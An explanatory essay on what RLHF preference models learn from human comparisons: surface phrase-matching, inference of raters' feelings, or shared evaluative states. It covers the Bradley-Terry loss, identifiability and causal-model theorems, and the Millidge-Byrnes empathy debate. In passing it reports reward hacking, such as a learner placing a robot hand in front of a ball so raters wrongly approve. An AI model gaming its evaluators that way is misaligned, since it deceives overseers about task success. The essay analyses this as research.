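# What preference models learn from human ratings: predicting approval or sharing raters' responses

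## How preference models are trained, and three things they might learn

A preference model is a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of AI outputs to score an AI system's outputs. Chatbot developers use preference models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the preference model scores text generated by another network, called the policy. Much of the literature calls the preference model a reward model. Raters are the people who compare the outputs, and approval means a rater's recorded judgment that one output is better than another.

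Someone who prefers a gentle reply to a brusque one usually feels something while choosing, but the training data contain only the choice. A preference model could learn to predict such choices from surface cues in the wording, by working out what the rater feels, or by developing an internal state that plays the same role as the feeling. These three methods may give the same scores on familiar text, but they could give different scores on unfamiliar text, which a policy produces a lot of during training.

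### From a choice to a score

To collect ratings, developers prompt a language model that can already follow instructions, draw two outputs and show both to a rater. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert uses the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One answer cites Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the colour to light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". The rater picks the Rayleigh answer, and developers add the pair to the dataset with that answer labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected".

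Some interfaces record how strongly raters prefer one reply over another. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the same course, Anthropic's early comparisons used an eight-point scale, from strong preference for one reply to strong preference for the other, with no ties allowed. Almost every developer reduces such grades to chosen and rejected before training. Meta was an exception with Llama 2, according to *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Lambert's accompanying textbook. It required a wider score gap for strongly preferred outputs, but dropped this in Llama 3 because the gains shrank at scale. Raters can also rank several outputs at once. For InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, they ranked four to nine per prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs.

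Comparisons are most useful for tasks that have no correct answer. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed the results together. A reader can prefer one of the poems without being able to write a better one.

A preference model is usually a language model with one added layer. The network processes the prompt and an output together and, at the last token, produces a long list of numbers that summarises them. The added layer takes a weighted sum of those numbers to give the score, r. The score could therefore draw on whatever the language model learned about people from its earlier training text, though it may not use any of it.

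To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at A's share of the combined strength, p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r turns this into a rule about scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

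The right-hand side is the logistic function, σ, of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 1/1.368, or about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Because only the difference matters, scores of 2 and 1 give the same probability as scores of 102 and 101. A score alone therefore does not show that an output is good.

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair it minimises the loss

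$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the chosen output scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if the chosen output scores 1 point lower, it is 1.31. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the score gap equals the probability the network gave to the rejected output, which is 27% when the chosen output is 1 point ahead and 73% when it is 1 point behind. Pairs that the network confidently gets wrong therefore affect training most. When raters split 73 to 27 over the same pair, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1. Developers typically make a single pass through the data because further passes risk overfitting.

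Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry rule "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". The loss matters more than the rule's accuracy for understanding what a preference model learns. The loss depends on the two scores and on which output the rater chose, so it is the same however the model computes those scores. Comparisons also give limited information about the feelings behind them.

### From a score to a policy

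Once trained, the preference model takes the raters' place. The policy writes an output y to a prompt x, the preference model returns r(x, y), and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The usual objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for drifting from π_ref, the model the policy started as. D_KL measures how far the two models' output probabilities have diverged, and β sets how strong the penalty is. A simpler alternative is rejection sampling, in which developers draw perhaps 10 to 30 outputs per prompt, keep the one with the highest score and fine-tune the policy on those outputs. Both methods move the policy towards whatever the preference model scores highly, including text unlike anything the raters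 compared. Researchers call such a gap between training data and later data a distribution shift.

Christiano and colleagues brought human comparisons into deep reinforcement learning in 2017, and Ouyang and colleagues applied them to instruction-following language models with InstructGPT in 2022. Other signals have since replaced some human ratings. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check answers automatically instead of using a rater. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a recent turn to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. A language model judges outputs by these criteria, and its verdicts are combined into one reward. Developers can also replace the rater with AI feedback by prompting a language model to pick the better of two outputs. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) list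 AI-generated preferences beside human ones, and point out that the models supplying them learned from human-generated data on the internet.

Some developers still use human comparisons alongside all this. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, crowd workers help improve the company's models through "preference selection", while post-training as a whole aims at the values in a written constitution. The statement about crowd workers covers Anthropic's models in general, so it is unclear how much their choices shaped these two. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, lists human-preference data among the post-training material, and Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes how customers can tune Gemini on their own pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses. OpenAI's *Public Summary of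 Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers synthetic data, interactions with the company's products and material from experienced professionals, but does not mention comparisons, so it is unclear whether OpenAI used them.

Using rubrics does not always remove the need for comparisons, either. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one network to write rubrics and another to judge responses by them. Both learn from a dataset of response pairs with recorded preferences, and the judge is rewarded when its verdict under the rubric matches the recorded preference.

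### Three competences

Suppose a user writes that her mother died three weeks ago, that the landlord wants the flat back by the end of the month, and that she cannot bring herself to open the wardrobe. Reply A begins "I'm so sorry for your loss", says the wardrobe can wait until the last week, and suggests that a friend sit with her while she starts on the kitchen. Reply B says bereavement is difficult, then gives a numbered checklist for clearing a property. A rater, who is not the user, warms to A, winces at B and chooses A. If three preference models each score A at 2 and B at 1, they all give A a 73% chance of being chosen and incur the same loss on this pair.

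First, a preference model might learn to match phrases. It would raise the score when "Sorry for your loss" appears near a word like "died", and lower it when a numbered list appears there. This model is capable of approval prediction, which means forecasting which output a rater will choose, using whatever cues work. The phrase may be a good cue, since kind replies to bereaved people often contain it. Such a model is plausible, as *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives preference-based reward models' tendency to overfit superficial artifacts as a reason for moving to rubrics.

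Another model, called the inferring model, estimates how the rater will feel when reading each reply, for example touched by A and put off by B, and computes the score from that estimate. It can represent feelings, in the sense that an internal variable tracks what a person feels and the network uses that variable in scoring.

In the sharing model, reply B itself produces a state that works the way the rater's aversion does. The state has negative valence, meaning that it counts against whatever produced it. It lowers B's score, would lower the scores of other cold replies to people in trouble, and would make the network less likely to write such replies if it also generated text. A model shares a rater's response when it has an evaluative state of its own that matches the rater's and drives the model's scores or choices.

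In that definition, "of one's own" concerns how the score is produced. A sharing model responds directly to the reply and the user's situation, without estimating what some rater feels. If matching the rater's verdict were enough, every accurate preference model would share the rater's response, and the question would be trivial. If a note is added to the input saying that this rater finds sympathy from software grating, the inferring model should switch its preference to the checklist, while the sharing model should remain averse to it. The sharing model would then no longer match this rater's feeling, because sharing is a relation between two parties and can hold with one rater but not the next.

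A real network could mix all three, using phrase-matching for routine cases and something richer for the rest. They are still distinct abilities, and a network can represent a feeling without sharing it. A card player who sees fear in an opponent's face and raises the stake has represented the fear correctly but doesn't feel it. A representation is defined by what it tracks, so an estimate of the rater's distress is still an estimate of distress whether the network uses it to avoid distress or to cause it. An evaluative state is defined partly by what it does, so a state that made the network favour the checklist would not be aversion to the checklist, whatever else it correlated with. The reverse is also possible, since a person can wince at the checklist without thinking about how anyone else would take it.

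Neither competence implies conscious experience. Both are defined by what a variable tracks and causes, which a researcher could establish without learning whether the network experiences anything. The field's vocabulary makes this easy to forget. Lambert traces the term "reward" in machine learning to the study of animal conditioning, and Yu and colleagues compare reward's role to that of dopamine. In RLHF, the reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust a policy's weights. "Feeling", when applied to a network, likewise means a state with a certain function. Theories of consciousness differ on whether the right functions would be enough for experience, and measuring scores and activations does not settle the question.

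### Dissociation

The three models agree with raters equally well on ordinary pairs, so measuring that agreement cannot distinguish them. Researchers need cases in which one competence is intact and another is missing or changed. Such a case is called a dissociation. The reasoning comes from neuropsychology, where the cases were patients with brain injuries. Some patients understand speech but can barely produce it, which is a single dissociation between understanding and producing speech. Finding other patients who speak fluently but understand little makes it a double dissociation.

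With preference models, researchers can arrange the cases themselves. Four changes to the grieving-user example should affect the models differently:

| Change | Phrase-matching model | Inferring model | Sharing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paste "I'm so sorry for your loss" above the checklist | Checklist's score rises sharply | Little change | Little change |
| Add a note that the rater dislikes sympathy from software | No change | Ranking reverses | No change |
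| Erase the internal estimate of the rater's feeling | Nothing to erase | Ranking lost | No change |
| Suppress the model's own evaluative state | Nothing to suppress | No change | Ranking lost |

Pasting in the phrase requires only access to the scores. Erasing and suppressing require access to the network's internals. They also require some confidence that the experimenter has found the right variable, which is much harder to get.

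A single dissociation, in which damage impairs one ability but spares another, may show only that the impaired ability is harder. Suppose a network has both an estimate of the rater's feeling and an evaluative state of its own. After an experimenter damages it, the network can no longer predict what unusual raters will feel, but it still ranks kind replies above cold ones. The damage may have hit the estimate and spared the evaluation. Or predicting unusual raters may be harder, so that any damage, even random noise, would have impaired it first. A second intervention that overturns the network's own ranking but leaves the predictions intact rules out this explanation, because the harder task should have failed first.

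A double dissociation shows that each competence can fail without the other, in the network tested and under the interventions used. The two may still share many of their mechanisms. Failing to find a dissociation is even weaker evidence, because the competences may be inseparable or the experimenter may not have found the change that separates them.

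## What comparisons can and cannot reveal about raters' feelings

Training can force a preference model to learn about raters' feelings only if their choices carry information about those feelings and the model would predict the choices less accurately without it. Either condition can fail. Different feelings can lead to the same choices, and if a cue always accompanies a feeling in the training data, the model can use the cue instead.

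### One choice rate, many feelings

Suppose a rater's choice between replies A and B depends on how much more the rater likes A (f) and how strongly the developer's guidelines favour A (d). If both are measured in units of score and their effects add, then under the Bradley–Terry rule the rater chooses A with probability σ(f + d).

One rater finds A much warmer than B, so f is 3, but A is longer than the guidelines recommend, so d is −1. Another rater feels no difference, so f is 0, but the guidelines favour A, so d is 2. The total is 2 for both raters, and each chooses A 88% of the time. A preference model that learns a gap of 2 correctly predicts how often both choose A, but its score can't be used to tell which rater felt something.

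Collecting more comparisons does not separate raters' feelings from the influence of the guidelines. Let F(y) be the feeling that an output y arouses and D(y) its standing under the guidelines. The choices depend only on the sum F + D. For any function h, replacing F with F + h and D with D − h leaves this sum unchanged for every output, so both pairs fit every possible comparison equally well. Separating F from D requires changing one without changing the other. If the developer withdrew the guidelines and d fell to zero, the first rater would choose A 95% of the time and the second 50%. This test assumes that raters stop following the withdrawn guidelines and that the withdrawal does not alter their feelings.

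Choice rates also depend on both the strength of a rater's feelings and how consistently the rater acts on them. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) starts from a more general form of the rule, which divides the gap between two outputs by a noise level τ before applying the logistic function. A gap of 4 with τ at 2 gives the same 88% as a gap of 2 with τ at 1, so a rater who acts inconsistently on strong feelings can produce the same choice rates as one who acts consistently on mild feelings.

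Developers usually pool many raters' comparisons, which hides still more about what each rater feels. A rate of 88% could mean that every rater chooses A 88% of the time, or that 88% of raters always choose A and the rest always choose B. Pooled choices may not fit any single set of scores. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the pooled raters prefer the first of three replies to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each by two to one. Each preference requires a score gap of log 2, or 0.69, so the gaps around the cycle would have to add up to 2.08, but the differences between three scores always add up to zero around a cycle. A network can hide the conflict by representing two of the replies identically, but it then predicts 50% where the true rate is 67%. A richer representation removes that error and exposes the cycle. Every rater may have had a definite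 feeling about every reply, but the raters have no common feeling that the score could track.

### Preferences and the route to a choice

Raters' choices can differ from their feelings because of guidelines, but also because raters skim, get tired or misread. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, modelled all such influences together. They divided a person into a reward function R, which gives the value the person places on each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains the person's rationality, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and looks for a pair (p, R) that satisfies p(R) = π.

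Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because a planner can output π whatever reward function it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann then construct three pairs that fit any behaviour. For a rater who always chooses the gentler reply, one pair describes someone who cares about nothing and picks gentle replies out of fixed habit. Another describes someone who values exactly what they choose and always picks what they value most, and the third describes someone who detests exactly what they choose and always picks what they detest most.

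Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out these contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. By this measure the contrived pairs are about as simple as any pair can be, because a short program can build each of them from π. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. A realistic account, with all the particular biases people have, is probably longer, but this is a conjecture that they support with qualitative arguments. All of this assumes a reasonable choice of programming language. More observation would not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the behaviour perfectly.

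Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People read each other's preferences all the time and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that people share such assumptions. A preference model could therefore still infer feelings correctly, but not from the comparisons alone. A preference model built on a language model may also draw on its earlier training text, in which many people explain what they did and how they felt about it.

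### What unlimited data would settle

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) ask the narrower question of how much we can learn about a reward function from unlimited data if we already know how values turn into choices. They group together reward functions that would generate the same data, since no amount of that data could distinguish them. The remaining ambiguity can matter, but it does no harm if a developer wants only the best policy and every reward function in the group leads to the same one.

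For choices that follow a Bradley–Terry rule, the groups are small. If people compare every possible fragment of behaviour, including single steps and empty fragments, their choice rates determine the reward for everything that can happen in the environment. Comparisons between whole episodes leave slightly more undetermined, because reward can move between earlier and later steps without changing any choice rate. Chatbot raters usually compare two outputs to the same prompt, which leaves at least one constant per prompt undetermined. Raters who never made a mistake would reveal only a ranking, but when choices are noisy, the rate at which raters pick the worse option also shows how close the two options are.

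This seems to contradict Armstrong and Mindermann because the assumptions differ. Skalse and colleagues take as given the rule that links values to choices, though they warn that people seldom follow such rules exactly. Even when the rule holds, the data determine only the total that enters it. For the two raters above, unlimited data would establish a gap of 2 but could not distinguish (3, −1) from (0, 2).

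The data also don't constrain the reward for events that never occur in training. If such events become possible later, their scores depend on the learner's inductive bias, meaning its built-in tendency to extend a pattern one way instead of another. Preference models have this problem under distribution shift.

### A cue that always accompanies the feeling

Suppose that in the training data a stock phrase, such as "I'm so sorry for your loss", appears exactly when the rater finds a reply comforting. A phrase-matching model adds 2 to the score of any reply that contains the phrase. An inferring model adds 2 to any reply that it expects the rater to find comforting. Against a plain reply with a score of 0, both models predict that raters will choose the comforting one 88% of the time, and both are right. A third model, which adds 1 for the phrase and 1 for the comfort, is right as well. The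 three come apart only on replies that the training data do not contain:

| Reply compared with a plain one | Phrase-matching model | Inferring model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the phrase and comforts (training data) | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Comforts without the phrase | 50% | 88% | 73% |
| Has the phrase but does not comfort | 88% | 50% | 73% |

Any split of the 2 points between the phrase and comfort fits the training data perfectly, and another million comparisons from the same source would not change that. The network's inductive bias determines which split it learns, and a fixed string of words is probably easier to detect than comfort.

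A few counterexamples would push the model only slightly towards learning comfort. Suppose that 5% of comparisons pair a comforting reply that lacks the phrase with a plain reply, and that raters choose the comforting one 88% of the time. The phrase-matching model can only guess on these pairs. Across the whole dataset, it would predict 86% of choices correctly, compared with 88% for the inferring model, and its average loss would be 0.38 instead of 0.37. A developer could easily overlook this difference.

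Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, call this kind of error causal misidentification. They also warn about confounding, in which a characteristic of users affects both what a dataset contains and which outputs people prefer. Because observational data have inherent limits, they recommend targeted interventions. Here that would mean deleting the phrase and asking raters to choose again.

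Researchers who study a finished preference model face the same difficulty. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derived bounds on how well an agent's past behaviour can predict what it will do in a new environment. They apply even on the favourable assumption that an internal model of the world guides the agent.

### The argument from robustness

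A good enough preference model might still have to learn about raters' feelings. A model that predicts well in every row of the same table cannot be relying on the phrase. If it also had to predict well when raters were in a different mood, worked under different guidelines or came from a different culture, other shortcuts might fail too, and the model might need an accurate account of why raters choose as they do.

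Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a general theorem of this kind in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They describe a task as a diagram of variables linked by cause and effect. An agent observes some of the variables, makes a decision and receives a utility, a number that measures how well the decision turned out. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best achievable. A local intervention changes one variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's value, for example by fixing it or adding a set amount.

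If the agent's regret is zero under every local intervention on the environment, and under every random mixture of them, its decisions determine the full causal diagram and the probabilities of everything that influences the utility. If the regret is small but not zero, the decisions determine an approximate causal model. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

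- The agent's decision does not change the parts of the environment that affect its utility.
- The best decision depends on the environment's probabilities, so that no single fixed decision is always best.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place.
- The task is not one of a few finely tuned exceptions, such as a variable that changes how widely the utility varies but never its average.

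*Math for AI safety* (2026) presents the theorem as a method for extracting an agent's world model from its behaviour when its utility is known, by finding the mixtures of interventions at which its decision changes. Suppose an agent predicts whether a rater will choose A or B and earns 1 point for being right. Let q be the unknown chance that the rater chooses A after an experimenter removes the phrase. The experimenter announces a lottery in which, with probability λ, she removes the phrase and lets the rater choose freely, and otherwise she sets the choice to B. A is then the correct prediction with probability λq, so a perfect agent predicts A only when λq is above one half, and switches from B to A at λ = 1/(2q). An agent that switches at λ = 0.57 treats q as about 0.88, and one that never switches to A treats q as 0.5 or lower. If an agent switches at the right point in every such lottery,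 its decisions encode the correct probabilities.

### From agents to preference models

Some of this applies easily to preference models. Richens and Everitt's decision tasks include classification and other kinds of prediction, because a prediction does not alter the thing predicted. Predicting raters' recorded choices is such a task. The theorem applies less directly once developers train a policy on the model's scores, because the scores then influence the text the model judges next, but Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to such cases.

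A related theorem about agents applies less well to preference models. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent that reliably achieves goals with many steps must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. If an event has a 50% chance of following an action, a perfect agent's behaviour on goals up to 51 steps deep reveals that chance to within 0.1. But the paper also proves that when an agent pursues only immediate results, even its optimal behaviour reveals nothing useful about the environment's probabilities. A preference model resembles this kind of agent because it gives one score to one output. A policy trained to hold long conversations is closer to the agent with many-step goals.

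The premise of robustness is the hardest to satisfy. Richens and Everitt's theorem requires low regret under interventions on every variable in the environment, which here would include the raters' feelings and the guidelines themselves. Developers typically test preference models on more comparisons like those used in training. Some of the required shifts also don't appear in the model's input. If a new group of raters dislikes sympathy from software and the input doesn't mention it, a preference model with fixed weights will keep predicting 88% where the right answer may be 12%. However well the model understood people, it could not meet the theorem's premise for that shift. It would need to be given a note about the raters, just as the theorem's agent is told which intervention has occurred.

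Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, weakened the premise by requiring good performance only on average and by allowing important facts to be hidden from the agent, as feelings are. Suppose two conversations end with the same message, but in one of them the user said earlier that sympathy from software annoys them. Raters who see that remark choose the sympathetic reply 12% of the time, and raters of the other conversation choose it 88% of the time. A model with the same internal state for both conversations can be right only half the time on average, 43% less often than the achievable 88%. To perform well on average on such pairs, a model must have a different internal state for each conversation.

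Nayebi stresses that tasks can force a model to draw a distinction only if they test it. Even perfect answers to either-or questions may show only which outcome is more likely, and recovering the actual probabilities requires asking the same question against several different odds. Nayebi also proves that when tasks come from several regimes with opposite best answers, an agent's memory must track which regime applies. Nayebi compares the variables that track this to the moods and bodily drives that modulate animal behaviour, but the comparison is explicitly about functional organisation. Tracking a regime means representing circumstances, which is not the same as sharing anyone's response to them.

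Even if a preference model satisfied Richens and Everitt's premise, the theorem would recover only the variables that influence the utility, which here is the accuracy of the forecast. A rater may feel uncomfortable with a reply but approve it because the guidelines require it. If that discomfort never affects the verdict, a model can predict the verdict perfectly without any information about it. The same is true of regret that the rater feels only after choosing.

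A causal model can omit a feeling even if it affects choices. Suppose a reply's text causes a feeling, which causes the choice. As long as only the text changes, a model that maps texts directly to choice rates predicts as well as one that estimates the feeling first. The causal model has to include the feeling only if shifts act on it separately from the text, for instance when raters arrive already upset. Estimating the feeling may well be a more efficient way to handle a large variety of texts, but that is a claim about what networks learn easily, which the theorem does not establish.

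The theorem also concerns what an observer could reconstruct from the model's outputs. Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, but showing that the network contains a variable for the feeling and computes the score from it takes more than this equivalence by itself. It takes evidence from inside the network. They mention one encouraging case, a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello. Other researchers found a representation of the board in its activations, and when they edited that representation, the predicted moves changed to match.

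At most, then, the argument shows that a preference model infers raters' feelings. It cannot show that the model shares them, because Richens and Everitt also show that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any utility defined over the same variables, whether that utility rewards comforting people or distressing them.

The need for a causal model does not guarantee that training will produce one. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal structure that its training data do not identify, and that it then cannot generalise robustly. If a phrase always coincides with comfort in the training data, those data do not identify the causal structure.

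### Modelling what raters believe

Modeling what raters believe about the outputs they judge can supply some of the missing assumptions. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) begins with an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because on video the hand seemed to be holding it. A learner that takes this approval at face value learns to put the hand in front of the ball. If the learner also has a model of what the raters thought they saw, it can attribute their approval to grasping.

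To formalise this, Lang and Forré describe behaviour by a set of features and assume that its value is a weighted sum of them:

$$\text{true value} = \sum_i \lambda_i R_i \qquad\qquad \text{rating} = \sum_i \epsilon_i R_i$$

Here λ_i is how strongly feature i is actually present, ε_i is how strongly the rater believes it is present, and R_i is how much the rater cares about it. A learner given the rater's beliefs can infer R from the ratings, then apply R to the features actually present.

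A rater's score for a reply might be the sum of a weight for sympathy and a weight for detail, each counted only if the rater believes the reply has that feature. If the rater gives a 2 to a reply they believe has both, the weights could be 3 for sympathy and −1 for detail, 0 and 2, or any other pair that adds up to 2. If they then give a 3 to a reply they believe is sympathetic but not detailed, only 3 and −1 fit. These weights imply that a detailed but unsympathetic reply is worth −1 to this rater, even if nobody has rated one. In general, Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible output are a weighted sum of the features that raters believed they saw in the rated outputs. Otherwise, some changes to the weights alter the true values but leave every rating the same.

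This corrects for mistaken beliefs, but it does not separate feeling from duty. The weight on sympathy includes everything that leads the rater to reward it, whether they are moved by it or are following an instruction to favour it. A developer could add the rater's feeling as a separate feature, but would then need to know how strong it was for each output, which is what they are trying to find out. Lang and Forré describe a similar problem. A belief model with the single feature "goodness" fits any set of ratings, but nobody could specify it without already knowing the true values.

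They also relax the requirement that the belief model be exact. A larger set of features is enough if a linear translation maps it to the rater's own features and agrees with the rater's beliefs. They suggest building such a set from the internal representations of large pretrained networks. The work is purely theoretical so far, and its main results assume that raters report numerical values instead of choosing between outputs.

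### Inferring feelings without ground truth

If researchers had examples of behaviour together with the values behind it, they could learn the link between the two directly. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network on behaviour paired with known rewards. The network performed close to the maximum on an earlier benchmark of imperfect behaviour. On simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when they were very poor. The method works only if later behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples. It also needs the true rewards, which researchers have when they set the robot's task themselves, but they have no comparable record of what a rater felt.

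*MTRec* (2025), a study of recommendation systems, illustrates the disadvantage of going without one. A person may click on a news story because of the headline and feel uncomfortable after reading it. The researchers call the private feeling that follows an action its "mental reward". They estimate it by inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infers a reward function from behaviour by assuming that whoever is acting is trying to obtain that reward. Here, they assume that users act to maximise their total mental reward. Later behaviour can carry information about earlier feelings, since someone upset by a story will probably avoid similar ones. The recommender then trains on the estimated mental rewards as well as on clicks.

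In a simulation of the shopping site Taobao, adding mental rewards raised one recommender's click-through rate from 54% to 68% and another's from 71% to 91%. In a seven-day trial on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users, average viewing time rose by about 7%. The estimates evidently help a recommender keep people engaged, but these results are weak evidence that the estimates measure satisfaction, because people can watch for longer while enjoying it less. Viewing time, like clicks, is behaviour, and the study was motivated by the observation that behaviour can misrepresent how people feel.

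The researchers concede that it is almost impossible to evaluate the estimates directly without ground-truth labels, and offer two indirect checks. In a dataset of book reviews, the average estimate falls over the first ten steps of users' histories, which they interpret as fatigue. A noticeable share of the actions users took also receive low estimates, which they interpret as clicks that users did not enjoy. But errors in the model would produce low estimates too. The assumption that users maximise their mental reward could also fail in the cases that matter most. If someone compulsively clicks on stories that make them miserable, the method will tend to give those stories high estimates. Checking for this would require users to report how they felt, separately from their clicks.

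## Whether shared responses would arise without being trained for

A preference model might have to infer raters' feelings to predict their ratings well, but it would not have to share those feelings. Shared responses could still arise as a by-product of how learned values generalise. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Millidge (2023) argues that empathy arises this way in mammals and might do so in AI systems, though he calls the argument "pretty speculative".

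### How value could spill over

The brain receives only a few kinds of reward signal, such as pain or the taste of food, but its model of the world has far more possible states than any animal could experience. According to Millidge, the brain therefore learns a reward predictor, which estimates the reward from the current state of the world model. The predictor learns from states in which the animal was rewarded or hurt and generalizes to others, including situations the animal only imagines while planning.

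The world model also has to use storage and data efficiently. Millidge argues that a brain with one concept of pain for itself and an unrelated one for everyone else would need at least twice as much of both. "I am in pain" and "you are in pain" therefore probably produce similar internal states, and a predictor that generalises smoothly gives similar states similar values. Once the predictor has learned that one's own pain is bad, it will also give some negative value to another person's pain, even though it learned only from selfish rewards.

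Millidge separates sharing another person's response from understanding it. Any powerful world model will represent what people think and feel, because that helps to predict what they do, but an agent with such a model need not care about them. His example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that can look up the utility of any state and so never has to learn a reward predictor. AIXI would model a person's distress perfectly but be indifferent to it, like the popular image of a psychopath.

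If Millidge is right, empathy should vary in degree and be strongest towards those most like oneself. He points out that people empathise more with members of their own group and with species closely related to humans. He also suggests that empathy may grow with a model's capacity, because larger models represent shared concepts better, but adds that they may also draw finer distinctions. The prediction about scale is therefore hard to test, since either an increase or a decrease in empathy would fit it. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) found that larger language models did better on tests of understanding other people's emotions, but that language models scored well below humans on a questionnaire about sharing them. The questionnaire result is weak evidence about Millidge's mechanism, because language models' descriptions of themselves don't reliably show how their values generalise.

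### Tofu, feta and the correction of errors

Byrnes (2024), in *Against empathy-by-default*, replies that the spillover would not last. Tofu and feta look alike and are both eaten with a fork, yet liking tofu does not make adults like feta. The world model has to represent the two foods differently because they taste different, and the reward predictor can use any difference between them. It can likewise distinguish eating tofu from watching a friend eat it, because only eating it fills one's stomach. Whenever the friend eats and the expected reward does not arrive, learning corrects the predictor's error.

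Suppose one's own meal has a value of 10, and spillover gives Ahmed's meal a value of 4. Watching him eat gives a reward of 0. If half the error is removed each time this happens, the value of his meal falls to 2, then 1, then 0.5, while the value of one's own meal stays at 10.

Byrnes concedes that spillover can occur briefly, so a baby who likes hugs might at first enjoy seeing someone else hugged. Byrnes also accepts that overlap in meaning lasts, unlike overlap in motivation. Thinking about Ahmed's tofu activates some of the same neurons as thinking about one's own, because both thoughts involve the concept of tofu. Byrnes thinks that evolved social instincts may use this overlap, but that the overlap alone produces no concern for anyone.

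In the comments on Millidge's essay, Byrnes had already asked why adults still have empathy if seeing someone else eat chocolate never delivers any chocolate. Millidge answered that people often do lose it, and become desensitised to things they see repeatedly. He suggested that where empathy persists, the brain may check whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then issue a real reward or punishment, which would make the prediction correct. He agreed that strong optimisation would probably remove the effect, but thought it could still give developers a "hook", a small amount of concern for others that further training could strengthen.

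So the essays disagree less than their titles suggest. Both writers think that lasting concern for others needs something to sustain it. Millidge sees that as an elaboration of something that arises in the brain on its own, while Byrnes sees it as the main thing to explain.

The speed of correction also depends on how harmful the error is. Byrnes still cringes when he sees someone punched in the stomach. In the comments on his essay, he explains that tensing one's stomach needlessly does almost no harm, so it is worth 50 false alarms to be ready for one real blow, and the brain should learn only weakly from the false alarms. He doubts that this weak learning protects empathy more generally, because he thinks the brain devotes far more neurons to judging whether a thought is good or bad than to deciding when to cringe.

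### What changes for a preference model

Both essays are about agents that receive rewards of their own. Applying them to preference models is an inference, and it weakens both arguments.

Spillover can occur only if a learner already evaluates its own states as good or bad. A person learns early that their own pain is bad, but a preference model is never hurt, and its scores are trained only on raters' choices. The language model it is built on may represent "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" similarly, but both sentences are usually about people, and neither describes the network's own condition. The similarity would show only that the model's concept of pain applies to anyone. For Millidge's mechanism to work, the language model would need to have an evaluative state of its own from earlier training. This possibility is relevant to attempts to measure self and other emotion directions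 inside language models.

Correction also works differently for a preference model. Valuing Ahmed's meal is an error because no reward follows, but a preference model's target is another person's verdict, so a response that matches the rater's can reduce the loss. Training preserves a shared feeling only as far as raters' choices follow it. Suppose an internal state makes the model score the gentle reply to the grieving user 2 points above the checklist, which amounts to predicting that 88% of raters will choose the gentle reply. Averaged over many raters, the gradient of the loss with respect to that gap is the predicted rate minus the actual rate. If 88% do choose the gentle reply, the gradient is zero and training leaves the state unchanged. If guidelines favouring checklists lower the rate to 50%, the gradient is 0.38 and training shrinks the gap, even if every rater still winces at the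 checklist.

Training does not favour sharing raters' responses over inferring them, because the same scores give the same loss however the model computes them. Judging a reply directly might take less computation than estimating the rater's feelings, but a model that matches phrases also avoids that estimate without sharing the rater's response.

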